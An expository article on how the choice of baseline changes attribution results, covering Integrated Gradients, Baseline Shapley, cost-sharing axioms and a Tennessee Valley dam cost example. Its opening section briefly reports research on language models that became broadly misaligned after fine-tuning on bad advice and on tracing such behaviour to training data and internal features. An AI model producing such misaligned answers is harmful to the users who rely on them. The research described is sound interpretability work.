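# Reference states in attribution: how the choice of baseline changes what a model's behavior is credited to

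## What a reference state is and where attribution methods use one

In machine learning, attribution means dividing a model's output, or a change in that output, among the things that produced it. These may be input features (the separate values the model reads, such as pixels or words), internal components of the network, or training examples. An attribution method compares the case that occurred with some other case and divides up the difference between them, so choosing a different case for comparison can change the result.

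Suppose a company runs a safety monitor, a model that scores messages from 0 to 1 for how much they look like fraud, and flags those above a threshold. One message scores 0.9, and an engineer wants to know why. To find out what makes the message unusual, the engineer would compare it with the average message, which scores 0.2, and so would have a difference of 0.7 to explain. To find out why the monitor flagged it, the engineer would instead compare it with a message just below the threshold, which scores 0.7, leaving a difference of 0.2.

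The choice of reference also changes which part of the message gets the credit. Suppose the message contains a link to an unknown site and a request for a password. The just-below message has the link but no request, so the request gets the whole 0.2 and the link gets nothing. For simplicity, suppose also that the average message has neither, and that a message with a request but no link scores 0.6. With the average message as the reference, a common rule, explained below, gives the link 0.4 and the request 0.3.

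The message that scored 0.9 is the actual state. The message on the other side of the comparison is the reference state, which many papers call the baseline. With both in place, an allocation rule (a formula) divides the difference in output among the parts. Many allocation rules satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions add up exactly to that difference:

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

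Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the actual state, $x'$ the reference state and $a_i$ the attribution to part $i$. In the monitor, 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9 − 0.2.

Completeness is a useful check that the attributions add up, but *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that for a rule such as Integrated Gradients it holds for any reference. Passing the check is therefore no evidence that the analyst chose a sensible one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) says that "changing the baseline changes the question being answered" and warns that a variable may look important only because its value lies furthest from the reference.

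Safety researchers use attributions to decide what to change in a model, so a misleading attribution can lead them to change the wrong thing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that a developer who can trace malicious behavior to particular training examples can filter them out before training the next model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tried this on a language model that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning (further training) on bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Retraining without the 20% of examples that attribution ranked most influential lowered the rate to about 40%. Retraining without the 20% ranked least influential raised it to almost 55%, even though those examples were also bad advice, and removing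 a random 20% barely changed it. Attribution can also identify which of a model's internal features affect its behavior. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used it at OpenAI to pick 100 candidates from a dictionary of features that typically has about two million entries. Turning many of the 100 up or down changed how often models misbehaved.

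### Where each family of methods puts its reference

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort attribution methods into three families, according to whether they score input features, components or training examples. The families grew up in separate research communities but share most of their techniques. Each also needs a reference, and the usual candidates look like this:

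| What receives the credit | Actual state | Reference states in use |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | The input as it stands | A blank input; an average input or a sample of ordinary ones; a contrasting input |
| Components | The network running normally | The same network with a component's activation set to zero, to its average, or to a value borrowed from another run |
| Training examples | The model trained on the full dataset | A model trained on an empty dataset; a model trained on the dataset minus one example; an earlier model from the same training run |

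In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) observe that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. The paper therefore represents the cause's absence with a blank, or neutral, input. For an image classifier this is a black image, and for text it is an embedding of all zeros (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model). The paper also advises developers to check that the model's score on the blank input is near zero. If it is, the attributions add up to roughly the whole output, and a reader can mostly ignore the reference.

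A blank is still a value, though. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model that reads blood sugar, where zero is a fatal level rather than a missing reading. If a patient did have a reading of zero, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference would give blood sugar no importance, because the reading matches the reference. Text models have a similar problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) rejects the zero embedding because the model never learned to treat it as missing information. It instead uses the mask token, which stands for "no information at this position" in the training of diffusion language models. Models that learn by predicting the next word have no comparable symbol.

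Using an average as the reference avoids having to find a neutral input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) says common choices include the population mean, samples from the training data, and references built for one kind of input, such as a blurred copy of an image.

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) prefer a reference that suits the question. A student who wants to know why grading software gave an essay a B+ should see it compared with essays that got an A−, rather than with all essays. They tried this on a lending model that had rejected a high-income borrower with a default score of 0.28. The average score was 0.14 for all applicants and 0.05 for accepted applicants. When the reference was all applicants, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. When it was accepted applicants, they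 received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Recently opened accounts received the largest attribution in both comparisons, so the choice of reference mattered most here for the smaller factors, which a rejected borrower might still want to know about.

For components, the reference is a replacement activation. An activation is the numbers a component passes on while the network processes an input. In ablation, researchers overwrite it with a reference value, run the rest of the network as usual, and record how much the output changes. Barez and colleagues say this value usually comes from a second run on an altered input, but can also be zero or the average activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds two more options, a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss (its error) and random noise in the input. It calls zero arbitrary because there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for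 a component. *FlyHack* (2026), which tests claims about a vision model built on a map of neural wiring, treats replacement with zero, average and borrowed activations as tests of different causal questions.

An attribution method can also combine reference states. Dupre la Tour and Mossing measured each internal feature against its average over a large set of prompts. They then took a second completion of the same prompt, one without the bad behavior, and subtracted its attributions from those of the bad completion.

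For training data, the simplest attribution method is leave-one-out, which subtracts the performance of a model trained without one example from that of a model trained on everything. The reference is therefore the full dataset minus that example. Influence functions approximate this result without retraining. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, argue that leave-one-out fails basic conditions of fairness, and they instead average an example's effect over many smaller datasets. These include the empty dataset, as *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (2023) spells out. If a dataset holds two copies of a useful example, removing either copy barely changes performance, so leave-one-out gives both a score near zero, even though the pair gets credit when its effect is measured from an empty dataset.

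*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) uses the model at the start of training as the reference. At each parameter update, the method estimates how the loss would have changed if the update had used only some of the examples, and it adds up each example's share over the run. The shares sum to the total fall in loss from the start of training. In fine-tuning, the starting model already has most of the final model's abilities, and the method credits the examples only with what fine-tuning changed.

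### Three choices that are easy to confuse

*Data Shapley* differs from leave-one-out in both its reference and its allocation rule. Measuring what the link adds to a message without the request also requires choosing what the monitor will read in place of the request.

An analyst chooses a reference state, an allocation rule and a way of making a part absent. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) described 26 existing methods by how each removes features, which model behavior it examines and how it summarizes the effects. They then recombined these choices into more than 60 new methods, which is decent evidence that the choices are separable. Sarpong and Commey make a finer distinction, treating "what does absence mean?" and "compared to what?" as separate questions.

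The Shapley value is an allocation rule from game theory. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ parts and $v(S)$ the output when only the parts in the group $S$ are present. Then part $i$ receives

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The bracket is the change in output when part $i$ is added to the group $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in output from adding $i$ when the parts are added one at a time, taken over all orderings. In the monitor, the link adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes after the request, so it gets 0.4. The request adds 0.4 or 0.2 and gets 0.3. The effects depend on order because the two parts interact, meaning that their joint effect is not the sum of their separate ones.

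For the same message and reference values, leave-one-out assigns 0.3 to the link and 0.2 to the request. That leaves 0.2 of the 0.7 unassigned, so leave-one-out does not satisfy completeness.

The Shapley formula takes $v$ as given and contains no reference state of its own. (Uniqueness theorems that single out the Shapley value take $v$ as given too.) Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, define Baseline Shapley by filling the gap in the most direct way:

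$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})$$

Features in $S$ keep their actual values, and every other feature takes its value from the reference. The monitor calculation worked this way.

Integrated Gradients, the rule that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced, never removes a feature outright. It moves all of them together:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

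The method moves the input in a straight line from the reference ($\alpha = 0$) to the actual state ($\alpha = 1$). At each point it takes the gradient for feature $i$, which is how fast the output changes with a small change in that feature. It averages those gradients along the line and multiplies the average by the feature's total change from the reference to the actual state. A feature with the same value in both states therefore gets zero attribution.

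These two rules can give different attributions even when the reference is the same. Sundararajan and colleagues take a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the whole rise in output, from 0 to 1, to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the reference to the input. Baseline Shapley credits each number with one half, because the output rises only after both numbers have changed, and each changes last in one of the two possible orders. Sundararajan and Najmi give a second example, the cube of the sum of two inputs, with inputs of 5 and 1 and a reference of zero. Integrated Gradients splits the total of 216 into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, and Baseline Shapley splits it into 170 and 46. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two rules "somewhat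 subjective", which seems right for the first example at least.

Merrick and Taly give an example in which two methods differ only in how they fill in absent features. A hypothetical hiring model recommends every man and no women, ignoring lifting ability. 90% of applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the output is 1 and the population average is 0.9, which leaves 0.1 to divide between the two features using the Shapley value. KernelSHAP, a widely used method, fills in an absent feature with values drawn at random from the population, and it credits the whole 0.1 to being male. The original SHAP formulation draws only from people who match the applicant on the features still present. It credits 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, even though the model doesn't use lifting, because anyone who lifts well in this population is a man. Someone checking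 the model for sex discrimination would therefore get rather different results from the two methods.

### The dictionary between cost sharing and attribution

Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients are both older than machine learning's interest in them. They come from cost sharing, the branch of economics that asks how the participants in a joint project should split the bill. Sundararajan and Najmi set out the correspondence:

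| Cost sharing | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Cost function | Model |
| A participant's demand | The value of an input feature |
| A participant's cost share | The attribution to that feature |
| Zero demand | Reference state |
| Shapley-Shubik method | Baseline Shapley |
| Aumann-Shapley method | Integrated Gradients |

In their definition, a cost-sharing problem is an attribution problem with three restrictions: the reference is zero, no input value is negative, and the output never falls when an input rises. The first restriction is minor in economics because zero demand has a clear meaning, such as a town taking no water from a shared reservoir. In a model, an input of zero may instead represent the color black or a blood test result that would be fatal.

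Sundararajan and Najmi see the freedom to pick a different reference as an advantage. To explain a rejected loan application, they would choose a reference that matches the applicant on anything the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that the explanation attributes the rejection only to things the applicant can change. They concede that this freedom burdens whoever has to choose and interpret the reference, and that sometimes no single choice is compelling.

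## What cost-sharing theorems say about the choice of reference

Economists have proved that certain allocation rules are the only ones that meet a chosen list of conditions, called axioms. Billera and Heath's *Allocation of Shared Costs* (1982) contains an early proof of this kind, and Sundararajan and Najmi used later ones to justify applying Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients to models. These theorems take the reference as given, so they don't determine which one an analyst should choose. They do help identify the models in which changing the reference matters most.

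### The axioms

Additivity requires that if a shared bill is the sum of an electricity bill and a water bill, each user's share of the total equals their share of the electricity plus their share of the water. For models, Sundararajan and Najmi use a slightly stronger condition, linearity, which also covers multiplying by a constant. If a model averages the outputs of many decision trees, linearity means that its attributions are the average of the trees' attributions.

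The dummy axiom gives a share of zero to any user whose demand never adds to the cost, or to any feature that never affects the output. In *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, Moulin and Vohra (2003) explain the idea as a ban on cross-subsidies and point out that people often prefer a competing principle, that equal demands should pay equally. For example, post offices charge the same for rural and urban letters although the costs differ. The axiom is easier to defend for models, because crediting a feature the model ignores would mislead someone checking for discrimination.

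Symmetry requires two inputs to receive the same attribution if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have the same actual value and the same reference value.

Affine scale invariance requires an attribution to stay the same when the analyst changes a feature's units or moves its zero point. Temperature should get the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit, provided the analyst converts the reference along with everything else.

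The last two axioms separate the two rules. Demand monotonicity requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising its actual value must never lower its attribution. Integrated Gradients violates this for the earlier function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a reference of (0, 0). At (1, 3), it gives the first number the whole output of 1. If the first number rises to 4, the second becomes the smaller one and the first number's attribution drops to 0. Baseline Shapley gives each number half the output in both cases, so the first number's attribution rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

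Proportionality requires the attributions to be proportional to the inputs when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the reference is zero. In cost sharing, this means that all users of the same good pay the same average price per unit. Baseline Shapley does not satisfy proportionality, as the cube of a sum shows below.

### Three paths from the reference to the actual state

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, describe a general form that covers both rules. Write $r$ for the reference and $s$ for the actual state, and choose a path $\gamma$ that leads from one to the other. Each input's attribution is the change in output that its own movement causes along the way:

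$$a_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt, \qquad \gamma(0)=r,\quad \gamma(1)=s$$

The first factor is the gradient for input $i$ at the current point, and the second is how fast that input is changing. Rules of this form are called path methods, and some average over several paths. As Sun and Sundararajan recount, the economist Eric Friedman proved that every cost-sharing rule satisfying additivity and dummy is a path method.

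Suppose two users want 5 units and 1 unit of the same good, and producing $q$ units costs $q^3$, so the total bill is 216. Supply grows from nothing to 6 units, and each user pays the added cost of whatever they receive along the way. Each user's share of the bill then depends on the path, meaning who gets how much while supply is still short. *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing* (Moulin, 2002) shows that every additive cost-sharing rule corresponds to a way of rationing a scarce good.

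| Rule | How supply reaches the users | Shares of 216 |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley (Integrated Gradients) | In proportion to their demands | 180 and 36 |
| Shapley-Shubik (Baseline Shapley) | One user in full, then the other, averaged over both orders | 170 and 46 |
| Serial cost sharing | In equal amounts until the smaller demand is met, then the rest to the larger | 212 and 4 |

Moulin and Shenker (1992) introduced serial cost sharing in *Serial Cost Sharing*. The user with the smallest demand pays an equal share of what the bill would be if everyone had asked for that amount. Here, the bill would be 8 if both users had asked for one unit, so the small user pays 4. The other user pays the same 4 plus the 208 that it costs to go from 2 units to 6. The rule protects small users from the costs that large users cause. Under the other two rules, the small user pays 36 or 46, which is more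 than the whole bill of 8 if both had asked for one unit.

*Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995 working paper, published in a journal in 1999) assumes additivity and dummy throughout and adds other axioms in pairs. Aumann-Shapley is the only rule that also satisfies scale invariance (indifference to units) and proportionality, and serial cost sharing is the only one that also satisfies demand monotonicity and a cap on what users of the same good can owe.

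Requiring scale invariance and demand monotonicity leaves only the random-order rules, which add users one at a time and may give some orders more weight than others. The first user in an order pays the stand-alone cost and the last pays the incremental cost. Adding symmetry gives all orders equal weight, which yields the Shapley-Shubik rule. No other pair of these four axioms is compatible with additivity and dummy, so a rule that satisfies additivity and dummy cannot satisfy both proportionality and demand monotonicity.

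Serial cost sharing gives shares that depend on the units in which demand is measured, which probably explains why attribution papers rarely use it. Suppose the second user's demand is recorded in half-units, as 2 instead of 1. The two recorded demands then rise together until both reach 2, and the second user's share goes from 4 to 9 although nothing physical has changed. A model whose inputs are age in years and income in dollars has no common unit in which they could rise together.

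The choice of path can change attributions in practice. In *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020), Ward, Kamkar and Budzik trained a tree-based classifier on 600 points in two clusters, then retrained it with up to 200 extra points scattered across the wider region. They used the original 600 points as references both times. Before retraining, Baseline Shapley (averaged over many references) and a straight-line rule both gave the two features about equal credit. After retraining, Baseline Shapley gave the first feature as much as six times the credit of the second, while the straight-line attributions stayed fairly stable. Baseline Shapley changes one feature at a time, which creates combinations far from the clusters, where the model had few training examples. The straight line mostly stays close to the data.

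Ward and colleagues, of the lending-software company Zest AI, prefer a straight path from the reference to the input when there is no reason to choose another. They call the uniqueness claims for each rule "irrelevant to the problem at hand" in most machine-learning applications. Sundararajan and Najmi similarly point out that, with a black reference image, the straight path passes through dimmer versions of the picture, whereas Baseline Shapley mixes black pixels with original ones.

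### Why uniqueness depends on a given reference

All the paths in the table start at zero demand. Cost-sharing theory does not treat the reference as a separate input. Sprumont and Moulin (2005), in *Fair Allocation of Production Externalities*, describe a method as computing shares from a list of demands and a cost function. Moulin and Vohra build the starting point into their definitions, where cost is zero at zero demand and paths run from there to the actual demands.

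In 2011 Sun and Sundararajan suspected that the cost-sharing theorems would also hold for other baselines, but they did not prove it. Sundararajan and Najmi later proved this by turning an attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems. The proof applies to any rule that satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance, as long as the model's gradients are bounded.

The first step is to measure each input by its distance from its reference value, so that the reference becomes zero. Inputs below their reference values are measured downward, so that all the distances are positive. By affine scale invariance, this doesn't change the attributions. A cost function never decreases as an input rises, but the model's output may, so the second step is to add a linear function steep enough to cancel every decrease. The sum and the linear function are then both cost functions. By linearity, the model's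 attributions are the cost shares for the sum minus the cost shares for the linear function.

Under some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only attribution rule that satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, demand monotonicity and symmetry. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, Integrated Gradients is the only such rule. Both results assume completeness as part of the problem's definition.

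The first step also shows why the theorem can't determine the reference. Suppose the model multiplies two inputs, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be their distances from the reference. With a reference of (0, 0), the cost function is $y_1y_2$. With a reference of (1, 2), it is $(y_1+1)(y_2+2)$. These are different cost-sharing problems, and the theorem gives a unique answer to each without determining which one to solve.

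None of the axioms compares attributions made from two different references. Integrated Gradients satisfies all of its axioms whether the reference is a black image, an average image or a picture of a cat, so the axioms can't exclude any of them. An additional axiom could require equal attributions, whatever the reference, whenever a model treats two inputs alike and their actual values are equal. That would rule out some references that give the two inputs different values, but it would still allow both (0, 0) and (1, 1). It would also make little sense for features in different units, because an age and an income can't meaningfully have the same reference value.

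Economists who measure from something other than zero must also choose a reference. Billette de Villemeur and Leroux (2016), in *Accounting for Needs in Cost Sharing*, argue that households should not pay more for having greater basic needs, such as the water a large family requires. In one of their schemes, households split the cost of everyone's needs equally, and each then pays for its own use beyond its needs. Suppose two households use 5 units each at a price of 1, with no fixed cost. They owe 5 each if use is measured from zero, but 6 and 4 if it is measured from needs of 2 and 4 units, respectively. The axioms don't determine those needs. The scheme takes them as data, with household size as a proxy. In a second family of schemes, the planner also picks a reference level of need.

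When no single reference is compelling, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging the attributions over many. Averaging preserves dummy, linearity and demand monotonicity, but the analyst then has to choose a distribution of references. In their example, a model multiplies two inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the inputs always match, the average output is 0.5, and the output for (1, 1) exceeds it by 0.5. If the inputs are independent, the average output is 0.25 and the difference is 0.75. Each input's average Baseline Shapley attribution is 0.25 in the first case and 0.375 in the second, even though each input taken alone has the same distribution in both.

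### Changing the rule and changing the reference

For the function $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$, the straight line from a reference of (0, 0) to the input (5, 1) passes through the points $(5\alpha, \alpha)$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. At each point, both partial derivatives equal $3(6\alpha)^2 = 108\alpha^2$, which averages 36 along the line. Multiplying this average by the change in each input, 5 and 1, gives attributions of 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$.

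Baseline Shapley averages each input's contribution over both orders. The first input adds 125 if it moves first and 215 if it moves second, for an average of 170. The second input adds 1 if it moves first and 91 if it moves second, for an average of 46.

| Reference | Output to divide | Integrated Gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 216 | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |
| (1, 1) | 208 | 208 and 0 | 208 and 0 |
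| (5, 0) | 91 | 0 and 91 | 0 and 91 |

Switching rules at (0, 0) moves 10 out of 216 from one input to the other. Moving the reference to (1, 1) removes the second input's share entirely, and moving it to (5, 0) gives that input all the credit. In the last two rows, only one input differs from its reference, so there is only one path and both rules must give the same result. This example is extreme and was chosen to be easy to check, but it shows that the credit can depend on the reference even when two rules agree exactly.

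### Products, where only the reference is left to dispute

For some functions the two rules agree whatever the reference. The simplest is the product $f = x_1x_2$. If $x_1$ moves first, it changes the output by $(s_1-r_1)r_2$, because $x_2$ is still at its reference value. If it moves second, it changes the output by $(s_1-r_1)s_2$. Baseline Shapley averages the two:

$$a_1 = (s_1-r_1)\,\frac{s_2+r_2}{2}$$

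Integrated Gradients gives the same formula through a different calculation. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the average of $x_2$ along a straight line is the midpoint of its two end values.

When the actual state is (1, 1), $x_1$ receives 0.5 with a reference of (0, 0). With a reference of (0, −3), it receives −1 and $x_2$ receives 2. Both references set $x_1$ to 0 and give an output of 0. They differ only in the value of $x_2$, yet the attribution to $x_1$ changes from positive to negative. This happens because $x_2$ is negative for three quarters of the way from −3 to 1, and while it is negative, any rise in $x_1$ makes the product smaller. Checking completeness would not reveal the problem, since the attributions add up to 1 both times. Cost sharing doesn't produce reversals like this because a cost function never falls when a demand rises.

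Sun and Sundararajan proved that the rules agree for all multilinear functions. These are sums of products in which no input appears more than once in the same product, so $x_1x_2 + 3x_1x_2x_3$ qualifies and $x_1^2x_2$ does not. In a product of $n$ inputs, the gradient for input $i$ is the product of all the others. At a fraction $t$ of the way along the straight line, each of the others equals $(1-t)r_j + t s_j$. Multiplying these out gives one term for every group $J$ of inputs that could be at their actual values while the rest remain at their reference values. If $J$ has $k$ members, its term has a weight of $t^k(1-t)^{n-k-1}$. The average of that weight along the line is

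$$\frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}$$

This is the weight that the Shapley formula gives to a group of $k$ parts, so the straight line gives the same average as adding the inputs one at a time in every order.

The rules still agree if the function also contains terms that each depend on a single input, such as $x_1^2$. For any other function, Sun and Sundararajan showed that the rules disagree for some pair of reference and actual state. Within the class of functions where the rules agree, only one rule satisfies additivity, dummy, anonymity (a version of symmetry), affine scale invariance and conditional nonnegativity. Conditional nonnegativity means that an input can't receive a negative attribution if it rises and its rise never lowers the output. This proof doesn't need proportionality, which Friedman and Moulin had criticized as unnatural because it covers only some cases.

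Sun and Sundararajan give the example of a firm that buys parts abroad. Its spending is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. The manufacturing department controls the amount and the procurement department negotiates the price, and the firm might use the attributions to set their bonuses. The agreed rule gives these results for three references:

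| Reference | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter | 8.6 | 62.3 | 15.1 | 86 |
| Last quarter, at the current exchange rate | 9.75 | 74.25 | 0 | 84 |
| Zero for all three | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |

The zero reference is useless for this purpose because a product measured from zero always splits equally among its factors, since it stays at zero until every factor is nonzero. Choosing between the first two rows is harder. The second uses the exchange rate the departments actually faced, which seems fairer if neither department could influence it, but it also charges procurement for 12 more units of spending, and no axiom determines whether that is right.

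We can treat the fraud monitor from the start the same way. Let $a$ be 1 if the message has a link and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 if it requests a password and 0 otherwise. The four scores fit the formula $0.2 + 0.5a + 0.4b - 0.2ab$, which is multilinear. If we extend the formula to values between 0 and 1, Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions as Baseline Shapley with either of the two references. Neural networks as a whole are rarely multilinear in their inputs, so the choice of rule usually matters for them as well.

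### When one reference value affects the other inputs

The reversal in the product example requires an interaction. Suppose instead that the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. Additivity and dummy are then enough to fix the attributions, as Sun and Sundararajan proved:

$$a_i = f_i(s_i) - f_i(r_i)$$

No other input appears in the formula, so changing one input's reference does not change the other inputs' attributions. Ward and colleagues reach the same result by showing that the path is irrelevant in such a model.

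For $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1), a reference of (0, 0) gives attributions of 2 and 1. Lowering the second reference value to −3 leaves the first attribution at 2 but raises the second to 4, so the second input looks twice as important as the first instead of half as important. An analyst with a purely additive model can therefore choose each feature's reference separately, but still has to choose carefully if the ranking matters.

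Changing the reference for one input also changes the attribution to any input it interacts with, by an amount that depends on the strength of the interaction. If the model contains the term $m x_1x_2$, changing the reference for $x_2$ by $\delta$ changes the attribution to $x_1$ by $m(s_1-r_1)\delta/2$. In the product example, $m$ and $s_1-r_1$ are both 1 and $\delta$ is −3, which accounts for the fall of 1.5.

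### Subtracting two attributions from a common zero

Sun and Sundararajan warn against explaining the change from one state to another by attributing each state from zero and subtracting the attributions. In the product example, when the inputs go from (1, 2) to (2, 2), only $x_1$ changes, and the output rises from 2 to 4.

| Calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| From (0, 0) to (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
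| From (0, 0) to (1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Difference between the two | 1 | 1 |
| Directly from (1, 2) to (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |

Subtraction gives half the credit to $x_2$, even though $x_2$ did not change. It is equivalent to following a path from (1, 2) down to (0, 0) and then up to (2, 2). On this path $x_2$ falls from 2 to 0 and rises back to 2, but $x_1$ is larger on the way up, so $x_2$ gains more credit than it lost. Both calculations add up to the correct total of 2.

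The subtracted result also depends on where the scale for $x_2$ begins. If the analyst records $x_2$ as its distance above 2, the common zero moves to the point where $x_2$ has its usual value, and subtraction gives 2 and 0. Subtraction therefore violates affine scale invariance even when the rule used for each half satisfies it.

The detour is harmless in an additive model, because each input's contributions on the way down and up cancel, leaving only its own net change. Neural networks have interactions, so the problem is worth checking for whenever someone compares two outputs by subtracting their attributions. OpenAI researchers subtracted attributions this way when they looked for features behind misaligned completions. They later tested the top-ranked features, which protects against false positives but not against missing a feature that ranked too low to be tested.

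### What affine scale invariance implies about zero

Cost-sharing theorems usually need only scale invariance, which covers changes of unit that keep zero in place, such as liters to gallons. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit moves zero, since 0°C is 32°F and 0°F is about −18°C. If two analysts explain the same model, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit, and both set the reference temperature to zero, they are comparing the actual day with two different days.

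Affine scale invariance does not prevent this, because it applies only when the reference is converted together with the data. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both satisfy the axiom, but a procedure that applies either rule and always sets the reference to the number zero does not. Sun and Sundararajan mention that some physical quantities, such as the Reynolds number of a fluid, have no natural reference point.

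The same thing can happen when an engineer rescales the inputs before training, which is common. Standardizing a feature means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so zero stands for the average. Suppose a lending model's score rises by 0.001 for every thousand dollars of income, the applicant earns $80,000 and the average applicant earns $60,000. Two analysts could both truthfully report using a zero baseline and still give income different attributions. On the raw data, zero means no income, so the attribution is 0.08. On the standardized data, zero means the average income, so the attribution is 0.02.

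## A worked case from cost allocation: the Tennessee Valley dams

The Tennessee Valley Authority is a US federal agency that has built dams on the Tennessee River and its tributaries since the 1930s. A single dam can deepen the river for barges, hold back floods and drive turbines. The 1933 law that created the agency required it to divide the cost of such dams among their purposes, even though much of each structure served all of them. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, gives a table based on the agency's own data, in thousands of dollars:

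| Purposes served | Cost |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Navigation | 163,520 |
| Flood control | 140,826 |
| Power | 250,096 |
| Navigation and flood control | 301,607 |
| Navigation and power | 378,821 |
| Flood control and power | 367,370 |
| All three | 412,584 |

Each entry is the cost of the cheapest system that would serve those purposes and no others. All later dollar figures for the dams are also in thousands. Those without a named source are calculated from this table.

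### Stand-alone and incremental cost

Building a system for navigation alone costs 163,520. This is navigation's stand-alone cost, for which the reference is no dams at all. Its incremental cost, for which the reference is a system that already serves flood control and power, is only 412,584 − 367,370 = 45,214.

| Purpose | Incremental cost | Stand-alone cost |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 45,214 | 163,520 |
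| Flood control | 33,763 | 140,826 |
| Power | 110,977 | 250,096 |
| Sum | 189,954 | 554,442 |

Neither column adds up to the total cost of 412,584. Charging each purpose its incremental cost would leave 222,630 unpaid, and charging each its stand-alone cost would collect 141,858 too much.

That surplus of 141,858 is what the agency saves by combining the purposes. Pairing navigation with flood control saves only 2,739, pairing navigation with power saves 34,795, and pairing flood control with power saves 23,552. The remaining 80,772 appears only when all three purposes share a system. Stand-alone costs leave out these savings. Incremental costs count them more than once, because each purpose is treated as the last one added and gets full credit for every saving it takes part in, so the 80,772 is subtracted three times.

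### The Shapley value from two starting points

The Shapley value charges each purpose its added cost, averaged over the six possible orders. Each purpose comes first in two orders, second in two (once after each of the other purposes), and last in two.

| Purpose | Added first | Added second | Added last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 163,520 | 160,781 after flood control; 128,725 after power | 45,214 | 117,829 |
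| Flood control | 140,826 | 138,087 after navigation; 117,274 after power | 33,763 | 100,756.5 |
| Power | 250,096 | 215,301 after navigation; 226,544 after flood control | 110,977 | 193,998.5 |

For navigation, the calculation is

$$\frac{2(163{,}520) + 160{,}781 + 128{,}725 + 2(45{,}214)}{6} = 117{,}829$$

The three averages add up to 412,584. There is a quicker way to get them, which rests on a lemma that Young credits to Lloyd Shapley: any cost function is a weighted sum of simple ones, each of which applies only when a particular group is complete. The Shapley value splits each of those pieces equally among the group's members. Navigation therefore pays its stand-alone cost less half of each saving it shares with one other purpose and a third of the saving that needs all three:

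$$163{,}520 - \frac{2{,}739}{2} - \frac{34{,}795}{2} - \frac{80{,}772}{3} = 117{,}829$$

If the flood-control system already exists when the agency decides to add navigation and power, the reference cost is 140,826 instead of zero, which leaves 271,758 to divide. Navigation adds 160,781 if it comes before power and 45,214 if it comes after, so its share is the average, 102,997.5. Power adds 226,544 if it comes first and 110,977 if it comes second, so its share is 168,760.5.

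Navigation's charge has fallen by 14,831.5 and power's by 25,238, with the same table and the same allocation rule. Flood control, as part of the reference, no longer receives a share of the savings. Navigation keeps all of the 2,739 it saves with flood control instead of half, and gets half of the 80,772 instead of a third. The same calculation works for the other two purposes:

| Already built | Navigation | Flood control | Power | Cost to divide |
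|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 117,829 | 100,756.5 | 193,998.5 | 412,584 |
| Flood control | 102,997.5 | in the reference | 168,760.5 | 271,758 |
| Power | 86,969.5 | 75,518.5 | in the reference | 162,488 |
| Navigation | in the reference | 85,925 | 163,139 | 249,064 |

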